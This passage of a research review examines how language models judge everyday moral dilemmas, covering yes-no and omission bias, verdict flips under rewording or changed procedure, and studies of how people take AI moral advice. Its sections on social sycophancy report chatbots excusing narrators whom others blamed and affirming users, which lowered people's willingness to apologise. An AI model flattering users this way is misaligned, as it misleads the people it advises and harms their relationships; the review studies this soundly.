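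Parikh mainly studied agreement with the user, which can look like a habit of saying "yes". Several older models agreed more often when the question became a statement ending in "right?". Much of this extra agreement vanished when they answered with letters instead of "yes" or "no". For one old model, MythoMax, the increase shrank from 32 points to 4, so the word "yes" accounted for most of its extra agreement.

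Many newer models agreed less often when the user added "right?", and they still did so after the switch to letters. A test that used only "right?" would have missed that other signs of what the user wanted made models agree more often. When the user said "I've settled on" an option before asking about it, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

### Where the pull comes from

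Two common explanations for people's tendency to say "yes" are that they want to please whoever is asking and that they have picked up the habit from hearing "yes" so often. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, reasoned that language models could help separate these explanations, since a model learns from the words people use without feeling social pressure. If the frequent use of "yes" were enough to produce the bias, models should lean towards "yes" as people do.

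Bhatt and Ivanova asked 16 models factual questions with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Most models had some bias, but its direction varied with the model family, the set of questions and the prompt. Three of the four families leaned towards "yes" on one set and "no" on the other. Bhatt and Ivanova take this as a sign that the human tendency is mainly social. The evidence is indirect, because these models learned from written text, which may contain a different mix of answers from the speech children hear.

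Cheung and colleagues found strong biases only in the chatbot version of Llama. In the same study as above, Bhatt and Ivanova compared eight pairs of models with and without fine-tuning. On average, the fine-tuned versions were less biased on both sets of questions, by between 0.04 and 0.17 on the same scale as b. Fine-tuning may help a model use stored information about iguanas, so that its answers depend less on a habit of saying yes or no. It can't supply a correct answer to a moral dilemma in the same way, so both results could be right.

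Parikh's tests of models at successive stages of training show that fine-tuning can create some agreement habits. Before fine-tuning, four model families with openly documented training had no clear tendency to agree more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but all four had one afterwards. None learned to resist "right?" at any stage, so the published training methods seem to lack whatever produced that resistance in newer commercial models.

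A bias can be removed without knowing its origin. Bhatt and Ivanova measured how much more probability a model gave, on average, to "yes" than to "no" over a balanced set of questions, then subtracted that difference from its later answers. This brought the bias close to zero and usually made the answers slightly more accurate. A balanced set can't be built this way from moral dilemmas, because they have no agreed answers, but asking each dilemma in both directions provides the same balance.

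## Which other changes of wording or procedure alter a verdict?

Besides the choice between "approve" and "oppose", researchers have changed small details of the story, the person telling it, the order of verdict and explanation, and the names of the options. They usually report a flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from those on the original version. Whether a flip is a fault depends on the change. An added sentence about the weather shouldn't affect who was to blame, but if the narrator admits to having behaved this way before, that is new information and may reasonably change the verdict.

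The *Fragility* study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva compares many such changes. The researchers had a language model write eleven altered versions of each of 2,939 AITA posts and collected 129,156 judgements from GPT-4.1, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen.

### How often verdicts change on their own

A flip rate needs a baseline because a model's verdicts can differ between runs even when the text stays the same. Across three runs on the unaltered posts, the share of posts with differing verdicts ranged from 3.9% (GPT-4.1) to 13.4% (DeepSeek) and averaged 8.3%.

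That average is a little too high for a fair comparison, because three answers have more chances to differ than the two compared in a flip. If two of the three agree and one doesn't, two of the three possible pairs differ. Two answers to the same post would therefore differ about two thirds as often, or roughly 5.5% of the time.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants changed their answers to controversial scenarios about 10–18% of the time on average. That range isn't directly comparable with the models' figures, which cover easy posts as well as hard ones.

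| Change to the post | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Surface edits** | | **7.5%** |
| Change a trivial detail | A conversation now happens over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Remove a background sentence | A post about body image loses the narrator's age, height and weight | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm that day | 8.1% |
| **Persuasion cues** | | **10.8%** |
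| Others support the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
| The narrator expresses guilt | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| The other person has a bad habit | A mother-in-law always expects others to pay | 10.6% |
| The narrator claims innocence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Others criticise the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
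| The narrator admits a bad habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| **Point of view** | | **24.3%** |
| First person, without the forum's language | "Am I at fault?" replaces "AITA" | 21.3% |
| Third person | "The main person" replaces "I" | 27.3% |

The surface edits had little effect on average, but the effect differed between models. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after these edits, about twice the rate at which it disagreed with itself across three runs. DeepSeek changed 8.2%, which is below its usual rate of disagreement with itself. Random variation can therefore explain DeepSeek's changes but probably not all of GPT-4.1's.

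Some of the edits may also have removed relevant details. One edit removed height and weight from an example about a quarrel over body image, where a reader might well want to know them. At least three of the four models changed their verdict on that example.

### Who tells the story

Retelling a post from another point of view changed many more verdicts, from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen. On 37.9% of posts, the verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but changed after a retelling. Models became less likely to blame one person alone and more likely to blame everyone or nobody.

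Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's voice as a clue to who was at fault. They may be right, but they changed the prompt along with the point of view. With original posts, they named the forum and offered its usual labels, such as YTA ("you're the asshole"), but with third-person versions they asked for an analysis of an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "Main_At_Fault". Mistral's trouble with the word "asshole" in the earlier study shows that labels alone can affect verdicts. To isolate the effect of point of view, researchers could use the same neutral labels for every version.

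As with Russo and colleagues' retellings, some meaning may also be lost, such as the regret in "I felt awful the moment I said it".

The models also explained their verdicts more confidently after a third-person retelling. The researchers consider this a risk for people seeking advice, but the change was tiny. The number of confident words minus the number of hedging words rose by 0.082 per 100 words.

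### When a change adds evidence

Persuasion cues changed verdicts more often than surface edits did, but some of those changes may be sensible. A narrator who admits a habit of overreacting gives the reader relevant evidence. Friends' opinions are weaker evidence, because the friends may have heard only one side. Yet adding that others thought the narrator was wrong had the largest effect of any cue, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

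Claims of innocence tended to backfire. In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who often gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asks for a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator asks whether she is sure and tries to change her mind, and she feels judged. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

The altered post described the same tea and the same conversation about it, but replaced the closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision?", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the models then blamed the narrator. Claude called the behaviour "paternalistic", and DeepSeek objected that the narrator had tried to influence the girlfriend's decision.

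The edit added a claim of innocence and removed a question that showed self-doubt, and either change could have made the narrator seem less considerate. Researchers could separate these effects by adding the claim while keeping the question.

Verdicts on this post were also unusually unstable. Across the eleven altered versions and four models, 26 of 44 verdicts flipped, whereas the average flip rate of 12.4% would give five or six. Across all posts, claims of innocence raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by just 1.9 percentage points.

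The researchers suggest that models give more weight to self-criticism than to self-defence. Human readers may do the same, since people have more reason to excuse themselves than to accuse themselves. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the altered posts, so the study can't show whether the models reacted more strongly than people would.

### Which verdicts are least stable

Models changed their verdicts most often when they had originally blamed nobody. The study gives two flip rates for these verdicts, 30.2% and 54.0%, but the higher one is inconsistent with the reported overall rate of 12.4%. The set of figures that includes the 54.0% gives a rate of 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person and at least 29.8% for every other type. Since just over 55% of the original verdicts blamed the other person, the overall rate would have to be at least about 18%.

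The lower figure is consistent with the overall rate, so it is the better estimate for the altered posts. The other rates in the set with the higher figure are probably too high as well. The ranking is more trustworthy, because verdicts that blame nobody are the least stable by either figure.

Repeating a question can help researchers find fragile verdicts before they edit any posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked about each unaltered post fifteen times and found that the more mixed a model's verdicts were, the more likely it was to change its verdict after an edit. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so a model can answer consistently and still change its verdict when someone rewrites the post.

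### Changing the procedure

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the post the same and changed how they asked for the verdict, using three alternatives to their standard prompt. In the first, they asked for the explanation before the label. In the second, they moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate text where a developer tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation. In the third, they gave the model only the post, with no instructions or labels.

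The order can matter because a label that comes last follows a text that may have raised points on both sides.

The table shows how often each alternative changed the standard verdict on 100 unaltered posts.

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
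| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| **Average** | **22.8%** | **22.5%** | **55.0%** |

Asking models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict made them slightly less likely to put all the blame on one person (67.2% of verdicts, down from 71.0%). Moving the instructions to the system prompt raised that share to 78.8%. The move may not be the only reason, because the published system prompt also shortened the label definitions and required the answer in a fixed machine-readable format.

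The researchers conclude that procedure matters more than the content changes they tested. The flip rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the 100 posts seem to have been harder to judge than the full collection. Verdicts that blame only the other person are the most stable, and the standard prompt gave them about 33% of the time on these posts, compared with 55.6% overall. A direct comparison would apply both kinds of change to the same posts and repeat the standard prompt on them.

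The procedure can affect people's judgements too. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies of dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others. Across these studies, they found that people could reverse their ranking of two actions when asked for the judgement in a different way. Both people and models are therefore somewhat sensitive to procedure, though these studies don't show which are more sensitive.

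### From verdicts to free advice

When models were given no instructions or labels, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The researchers' classifier could not identify a verdict in 21% of replies. Models often offered sympathy and practical suggestions instead.

The classifier, another language model, may have caused part of this drop. The two people who sorted a sample of replies by hand agreed with each other on about two thirds of them, but with the classifier on only about half. The classifier found no verdict in 40% of these replies, while the people found none in 15–19%. It may have missed gently worded criticism.

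Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Even if all the replies without an identified verdict had blamed the narrator alone, the share with that verdict would have risen only to about 30%. If the classifier had mislabelled a third of the replies that blamed the narrator, a true share of 38.2% would have appeared as about 25%, still far above the observed 9.2%.

The classifier was also much better at the simpler task of judging whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, alone or with others. On this measure, with altered posts included, 775 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 100 changed the other way. The shift away from blame therefore seems real, but its exact size is uncertain.

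This doesn't necessarily mean the models judged the narrators' behaviour differently. A reply that suggests apologising may imply fault without stating it. The standard prompt tells the model to assign blame, whereas a model given only the post can choose what kind of reply to give. Huang's free-text replies were much easier to sort because the models had to name a course of action.

### Reasoning models

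Models that write out their reasoning before they answer might be less sensitive to the procedure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them on 1,200 original and altered posts, using the three procedures with labels. The table shows how often a model gave the same verdict under all three.

| Reasoning model | Same verdict | Comparison model | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 69.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% |
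| DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% | DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 64.0% | Qwen2.5 72B | 59.6% |
| o3-mini | 78.4% | GPT-4.1 | 58.9% |

Only the first two rows compare closely matched models, and their differences are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, but the two also differ in ways other than reasoning. All eight models are now old, so newer reasoning models might do better.

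The written reasoning may have helped so little because, in 58.3% of the examples, the model took a side within the first third of its analysis, before it had properly considered both people. Models also rechecked their reasoning more often on posts where their verdicts were unstable, but the rechecking may not have caused the instability, since difficult posts would encourage both.

Reasoning did reduce omission bias on OMIT and the bias towards "no" in several of Huang's models. These results are compatible, because a model can stop consistently favouring one answer and still change its verdict unpredictably when the procedure changes.

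### Irrelevant experiences

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tests whether an unrelated experience affects a model's judgement. Before each dilemma, the researchers inserted a short story about something that had happened to "you", such as a peaceful Saturday breakfast, an evening spent untangling your hair, or an encounter with a foul-smelling drunk at a railway station. They read each answer's probability directly from the models, so random sampling couldn't cause the differences in judgement.

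Some small models changed their answers when a story came before the question, even if the right choice was obvious, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Llama 3.2 3B gave the moral option a probability of 96% without a story and 66% after an unpleasant one. Most of this drop had little to do with the story being unpleasant, because the probability also fell to 75% after a neutral story and 74% after a pleasant one.

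GPT-4.1 stayed above 98% on these easy choices. On ambiguous ones, its probabilities moved by 10 to 11 points on average, whatever the tone of the story. It was much less stable when it judged other people's conduct in one-line situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank. Its probability of calling the conduct wrong was 55% without a story, 61% after a neutral story and 87% after an unpleasant one.

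In a test on 250 AITA posts, the stories also changed the models' verdicts, but in no consistent direction. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to them.

One possible explanation comes from the written reasoning of Qwen3 4B, which suggested that an earlier experience might have put the person in a bad mood and influenced their decision. The researchers wanted to know what the model would choose, but it seems to have predicted what someone in the story would do. If other models also read the prompt this way, the stories were relevant to the question they were answering.

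### The names of the options

The names of the options can change an answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated part of Takemoto's experiment with driverless cars and found a flaw in how he generated the scenarios. "Case 1" spared the larger group about three times as often as "Case 2" did, and also spared elderly people and pets more often. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer saving larger groups, elderly people and pets.

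Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and then renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". The new names changed 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers, 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Random answers would change half the time, so Llama 2 7B's answers under one set of names did not help predict its answers under the other.

To check whether the models understood the task, the researchers also gave them a choice between killing people and sparing everyone. Averaged over eight prompt versions for each type of label, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare everyone 99% of the time with the "Case" names and 94% with the letters. So its changing verdicts on the dilemmas weren't just a failure to follow instructions. Llama 2 7B did little better than chance with the letters, so it may not have understood the format.

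Oh and Demberg compared the largest model's answers across sets of three prompts, using scenarios that differed in only one respect. The three answers weren't all the same in 16% of cases when the choice was between humans and pets, but in 70% when it was between men and women. Choosing at random would give 75%. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason reliably about complex moral dilemmas, but some of the largest model's inconsistency could have a simpler cause. If it has no preference between men and women, it still has to pick one, and the name of an option may be enough to decide which.

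### Debates between models

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, models saw one another's verdicts on 1,000 disputed AITA posts. In one procedure, two models answered separately and, if they disagreed, read each other's answers and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6–3.1% of these debates, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28–41%.

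Claude's verdict seemed to influence GPT-4.1 much more when the models took turns. If Claude answered first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered separately. If GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed only about 40% of the time, so Claude disagreed more often after seeing GPT-4.1's verdict than when the two answered separately.

Changing a verdict after reading a good argument is sensible, so these figures alone don't show that a model is unreliable. The effect of speaking order is harder to justify, because either model can make the same arguments whether it goes first or second. But the researchers ran each debate only once, so they can't say how often a debate would have ended differently by chance.

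### Changes that should alter the verdict

Models can change their verdicts too easily, but they can also fail to change them when they should. Schröder and colleagues took 30 short descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour and substantially changed their meaning by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. They asked 374 people and four models to rate the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original or the reworded items.

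| Original | Reworded | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | …to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | …rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | …to kill rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Rewording the items shifted people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur came closer to people, with average shifts of 1.18 and 1.25. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97–0.99 for the original items, but only 0.46–0.64 for the reworded ones.

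Schröder and colleagues argue that models respond more to how similar two texts look than to what they mean. Some of the reworded items were odd, such as one about closing a lift door on an "elderly mosquito", and models might treat such phrases as mistakes. But both people and models were told in the prompt that strange wording was intentional, and changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" produced an ordinary sentence.

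A low flip rate is therefore not enough to show that a model judges well, because a program that cleared every narrator would never change its verdict. Researchers can detect such a program by mixing edits that shouldn't matter with edits that should. In the moving-day post, for example, one version could change the colour of the van, and another could say that the cousin hadn't packed because she had broken her arm that morning.

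## Do the biases found in tests reach people who ask for advice?

Few people who ask a chatbot for moral advice tell it to answer in one word. They describe a problem, often hint at what they want to do, and keep talking after the first reply. A bias measured with forced answers might disappear in such a conversation, or a stronger influence might outweigh it.

### How many people ask

In October 2026, the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published a poll of 2,000 British adults in a briefing called *The Imitation Game*. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% of respondents and 42% of Generation Z adults use chatbots for personal guidance. More than half of these users find AI more helpful than family and friends.

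An earlier poll, Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025), found that 18% of British adults had asked AI for advice about personal problems at least once. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the three-point difference is weak evidence that the share has grown.

Chat logs give better evidence of change. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 Americans donated labels for 140,834 messages they had sent to chatbots since December 2022. To label the messages, a language model picked out personal questions with no factual answer, then separated requests for a judgement, a decision or a ready-made message from requests for help with thinking. The researchers call the first group oracle use. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is an example, whereas asking what might make a manager's criticism fair counts as a request for help with thinking.

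The number of oracle requests per person more than doubled each year. These requests also became a larger share of personal questions, but not of all messages, because people were using chatbots more for everything. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of personal request. Cheng and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots for personal matters, so their data don't measure how common oracle requests are in the population. In a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the overall share of oracle requests didn't rise.

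Some of these requests closely resemble test items. One of the researchers' examples, "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?", could be the title of an AITA post.

### Siding with the person who asks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Older tests checked whether models agreed with false claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Someone who describes a quarrel may make no claim that a researcher can check, but would usually like to hear that they behaved well. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines social sycophancy more broadly, as the excessive protection of a user's "face", the good image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others.

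Cheng and colleagues tested whether models excuse narrators whom users of the Reddit forum AITA had blamed. In one post, a narrator had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top commenter blamed the narrator, saying that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered NTA ("not the asshole") and called the intention to clean up "commendable". Eight models excused an average of 42% of the narrators whom the forum had blamed, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

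A second study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, covered 11 models and 2,000 posts whose narrators the forum had blamed. The models replied freely, and another model sorted the replies by whether they explicitly affirmed what the user had done. The researchers left out replies that did neither and calculated:

> endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

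The average rate on these posts was 51%. The human rate was zero only because the researchers had chosen posts with a verdict against the narrator. Many individual commenters would have excused some of these narrators, so the gap exaggerates the difference between a chatbot and an ordinary adviser.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, raise a related objection, that Reddit users tend to be argumentative. They compared a chatbot with people who gave advice in live text chats about how much of a possible lottery prize to donate to charity. The chatbot openly or implicitly affirmed the other person's choice in 87% of chats, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Models therefore seem more affirming than both Reddit users and ordinary people, although keeping some of a prize is much easier to excuse than most behaviour that AITA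 condemns.

### Approving both sides

A model that excuses a narrator may be siding with the user, or it may have more lenient standards than the forum. Retelling the quarrel from the other person's point of view, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggested, helps to show which. In an example from Klem and Peters (2026), *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out with her colleagues.

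In the original test, models approved both sides in nearly half of AITA cases, but a program that cleared 70% of narrators at random, without reading the posts, would clear both sides in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). The models also had to answer either YTA ("you're the asshole") or NTA ("not the asshole"), so one that judged neither person to blame would have to answer NTA twice. Researchers could separate leniency from loyalty to the user by adding a version in which a bystander describes the quarrel and asks about each person in turn.

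Klem and Peters gave 1,000 such pairs to newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They tested each model through its consumer chat app and its API, the interface that developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek approved both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43% in the app. The apps were generally worse than the APIs on the other kinds of social sycophancy the study measured, such as softening deserved criticism.

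These differences also matter for tests of omission bias and yes–no bias. A test with over a million prompts, like Huang's, is hardly practical without an API, and chat apps add their own hidden instructions and safety measures. Even a reliable result from such a test may not hold for the chat apps that most people use.

### What affirmation does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments on how affirming replies affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined being the narrator in a dilemma based on AITA, where the forum had blamed the narrator but GPT-4o hadn't. They read a reply that either affirmed the narrator's conduct or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either affirming or not. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how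 willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Effect of the affirming reply or chatbot | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because participants already had firm opinions about them. These experiments compared two kinds of advice, so part of each difference may be because the less affirming advice made people more willing to apologise. They also measured intentions and did not check whether anyone apologised. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title includes three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports the same reduction in people's willingness to take responsibility.

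Participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher for quality and were more willing to use the affirming chatbot again. Some people have good reasons for this preference. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots, those who valued affirmation often lacked friends or relatives who could offer it. Others distrusted the affirmation, and one described chatbots as "too pro-me".

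### How "no" can please the user

Many chatbots lean towards "no" in yes–no tests. This is compatible with a tendency to side with the user, because siding with someone can mean saying "no". If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", a model can tell them what they hope to hear by contradicting them, as in Cheng and colleagues' example, "No, you did not do anything wrong".

The man who left his cousin's half-packed van to play in a concert might ask any of these questions:

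| Question | What "no" tells him | Does "no" take his side? |
|---|---|---|
| Was I wrong to leave? | He behaved acceptably | Yes |
| Should I apologise? | He needn't do anything | Yes |
| Was she wrong to ask me for money? | His complaint is unfair | No |
| Should I tell the family how she treated me? | He should keep quiet | No, if he wants to tell them |

A model with a fixed bias towards "no" would please him with the first two answers and annoy him with the last two. On AITA, the standard question is whether the narrator did wrong, so "no" always clears the narrator. A researcher who asked only that question couldn't tell whether the model was biased towards the word "no" or towards the user.

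When a user asks "Should I apologise?", a bias towards answering "no", a bias towards inaction and a tendency to please the user would all lead a model to advise against apologising, which would leave the quarrel unrepaired.

In free conversation, the model doesn't have to choose between "yes" and "no", so a bias towards either word is less likely to affect its advice. The chatbots that favoured existing policies suggest that a preference for inaction can persist. The user's hints can also sway the model, as in Parikh's tests. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' responses are gentler when nobody asks for a verdict.

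### When the test answer and the advice differ

The donation study shows how much a model's advice can differ from its answer in a test. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97 prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts, whether they asked it to answer as a participant or as an adviser. In live chats with people making the decision, it suggested giving about £37 on average when it named a sum. The human advisers suggested about £36.

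The researchers think the model adapted to what each user wanted. Someone who had seen only the 20 identical answers would have expected the chatbot to urge everyone to give the money away. The same could happen with omission bias. A model that chooses inaction in a test might support a user who has already decided to act, and might encourage inaction more strongly in one who wants an excuse to do nothing. An average over many users could then show little bias, even though the advice had strengthened each user's original inclination.

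This comparison involved one decision and one model. It concerned the model's stance on giving, so it can't show whether a bias caused by wording or the default would be as easy to change.

### Whether advice changes people's judgements

A biased recommendation matters more if people accept it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people accept moral advice from AI in three studies with everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell their uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to +50 (the generous one).

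In the first study, 189 people in Britain judged six dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from a philosopher. Some participants received only selfish advice and others only generous advice. Those who received selfish advice gave judgements about 13 points closer to the selfish option than those who received generous advice. The supposed author made no clear difference to this effect, although participants considered the philosopher more reliable. Because everyone received advice, the study can't show how far either group moved from its original opinion.

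In the second study, 490 people judged a dilemma before and after using a chatbot called AdviceAI. The chatbot first gave them either sensible or absurd advice on other problems. For example, it told one person who asked about lazy teammates on a group project that daily interpretive dance might help. It then gave advice on the dilemma. Judging from the published estimates, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the earlier advice had been sensible or absurd. Generous advice moved them about 6 to 11 points in the other direction. Landes and colleagues chose the two dilemmas in this study because the advice had worked well on them before, so the effect would probably be smaller for everyday dilemmas in general.

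The third study, with 663 people, tested whether the reasons mattered. All participants received selfish advice, but the justification varied.

| Justification | Average change in judgement |
|---|---|
| Good reasons, as in the earlier studies | about 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons, such as laptops becoming sentient | 7 points more generous |

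The first figure is an estimate from the combined average for the top two groups. The difference between those groups could be due to chance, and Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something is obviously wrong with it. The study could have missed a small benefit from good reasons, but it shows that a recommendation without reasons can change people's judgements. This is worrying if the recommendation depends on how they worded the question.

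People may also act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, though these are their own accounts of what they did. When Maier and colleagues used real money, advice made no clear difference to how much people gave. Participants who had talked to the chatbot gave £25.80 of the £97 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. Each average has a margin of error of about £4, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

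The two projects' results are compatible. Landes and colleagues decided in advance what the advice would recommend, so it often opposed what participants thought. Maier and colleagues let the advisers respond freely, and an adviser who mostly supports a person's existing plan has little chance to change it.

Experience with AI may not change how easily people are influenced by it. In another experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), frequent users of AI were no more susceptible to sycophancy than other participants.

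### Advice compared with an ethicist's

People often think highly of chatbots' moral advice. Christian Terwiesch and colleagues at the Wharton School compared ChatGPT's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, participants who didn't know which was which preferred the chatbot's advice 59.6% of the time. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online saw no significant difference in value between the two. Both reports could be accurate if the preference wasn't statistically significant.

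Danica Dillion and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the chatbot. In their study, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

These ratings are good evidence that people find the advice impressive, but much weaker evidence that it is right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Terwiesch himself told Scientific American that a persuasive writer can convince readers that the advice is good. Appiah suggested that the model had found a "cultural average". Advice close to what most people already believe would appeal to a random group of them.

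A model can get high ratings for its advice and still have the biases found in tests. Participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a quarrel. Raters also can't notice that a model contradicts itself unless they see its advice for both versions of a dilemma.

### The experiment nobody has done

No published experiment seems to have tested whether omission bias or yes–no bias in a model's advice affects users' decisions. The donation study comes closest, and Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who ran the original bias experiments, worked on it too. But it varied who gave the advice, and kept the default and the wording of the question the same.

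Existing results give a rough idea of what such an experiment might find. Suppose rewording a question changes a chatbot's recommendation for 30 of every 100 users, as it would for the invented model in the roommate example. In Landes and colleagues' first study, people's judgements differed by 13 points between opposite recommendations. The wording would then shift the average judgement by about 4 points out of 100 (0.30 × 13). An individual would hardly notice this, although the effect could add up across millions of users. Free conversation could make the shift smaller still.

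To test whether these biases reach people who ask for advice, researchers could give participants an everyday dilemma with one of two defaults and have them open the chat with one of two opposite questions. Participants would then talk freely with the chatbot and make a choice with real consequences. The study would also need a group that gets no advice, because people may themselves prefer inaction, and reversing the default could then change their decisions even if the chatbot had no influence. The researchers would need to check whether the default made more difference with the chatbot than without it. People's judgements vary so much that detecting an effect of 4 points would probably take well over a thousand participants.

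## Is a preference for inaction a mistake?

An experiment of that kind could show that chatbots make people more passive, but not whether this is bad. The word "bias" suggests an error, though philosophers have argued for half a century about the closely related question of whether it is worse to do harm than to let it happen.

### The case that it is an error

Lee and colleagues give surgery as an example. A model with omission bias may advise going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advise against scheduling the same operation if it isn't. The patient's condition and the risks and benefits are the same in both cases. Whether the operation is the better choice doesn't depend on whether someone has booked it, so one of the two recommendations must be wrong.

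Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, made a similar argument about newborn babies. When a baby had Down's syndrome and a blocked intestine, parents and doctors sometimes decided against an operation and the baby died, while a baby with Down's syndrome and a healthy intestine lived. Rachels objected that the state of the intestine had no bearing on whether the child's life was worth preserving. It mattered only because a baby with a blockage would die if nobody acted, so people were deciding about life and death on "irrelevant grounds".

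The argument doesn't apply when two outcomes are about equally good, because a person then loses nothing by choosing whichever takes less effort, and may sensibly do nothing under both defaults. Lee and colleagues chose contested scenarios for OMIT, so some of the double "no" answers could be such tie-breaks. The argument also assumes that the default isn't itself a moral reason, an assumption many philosophers reject.

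### Doing harm and allowing it

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A person does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to it or failing to stop it. Foot argued that people's right against interference is generally stronger than their right to be helped, so doing harm usually needs more justification than allowing it.

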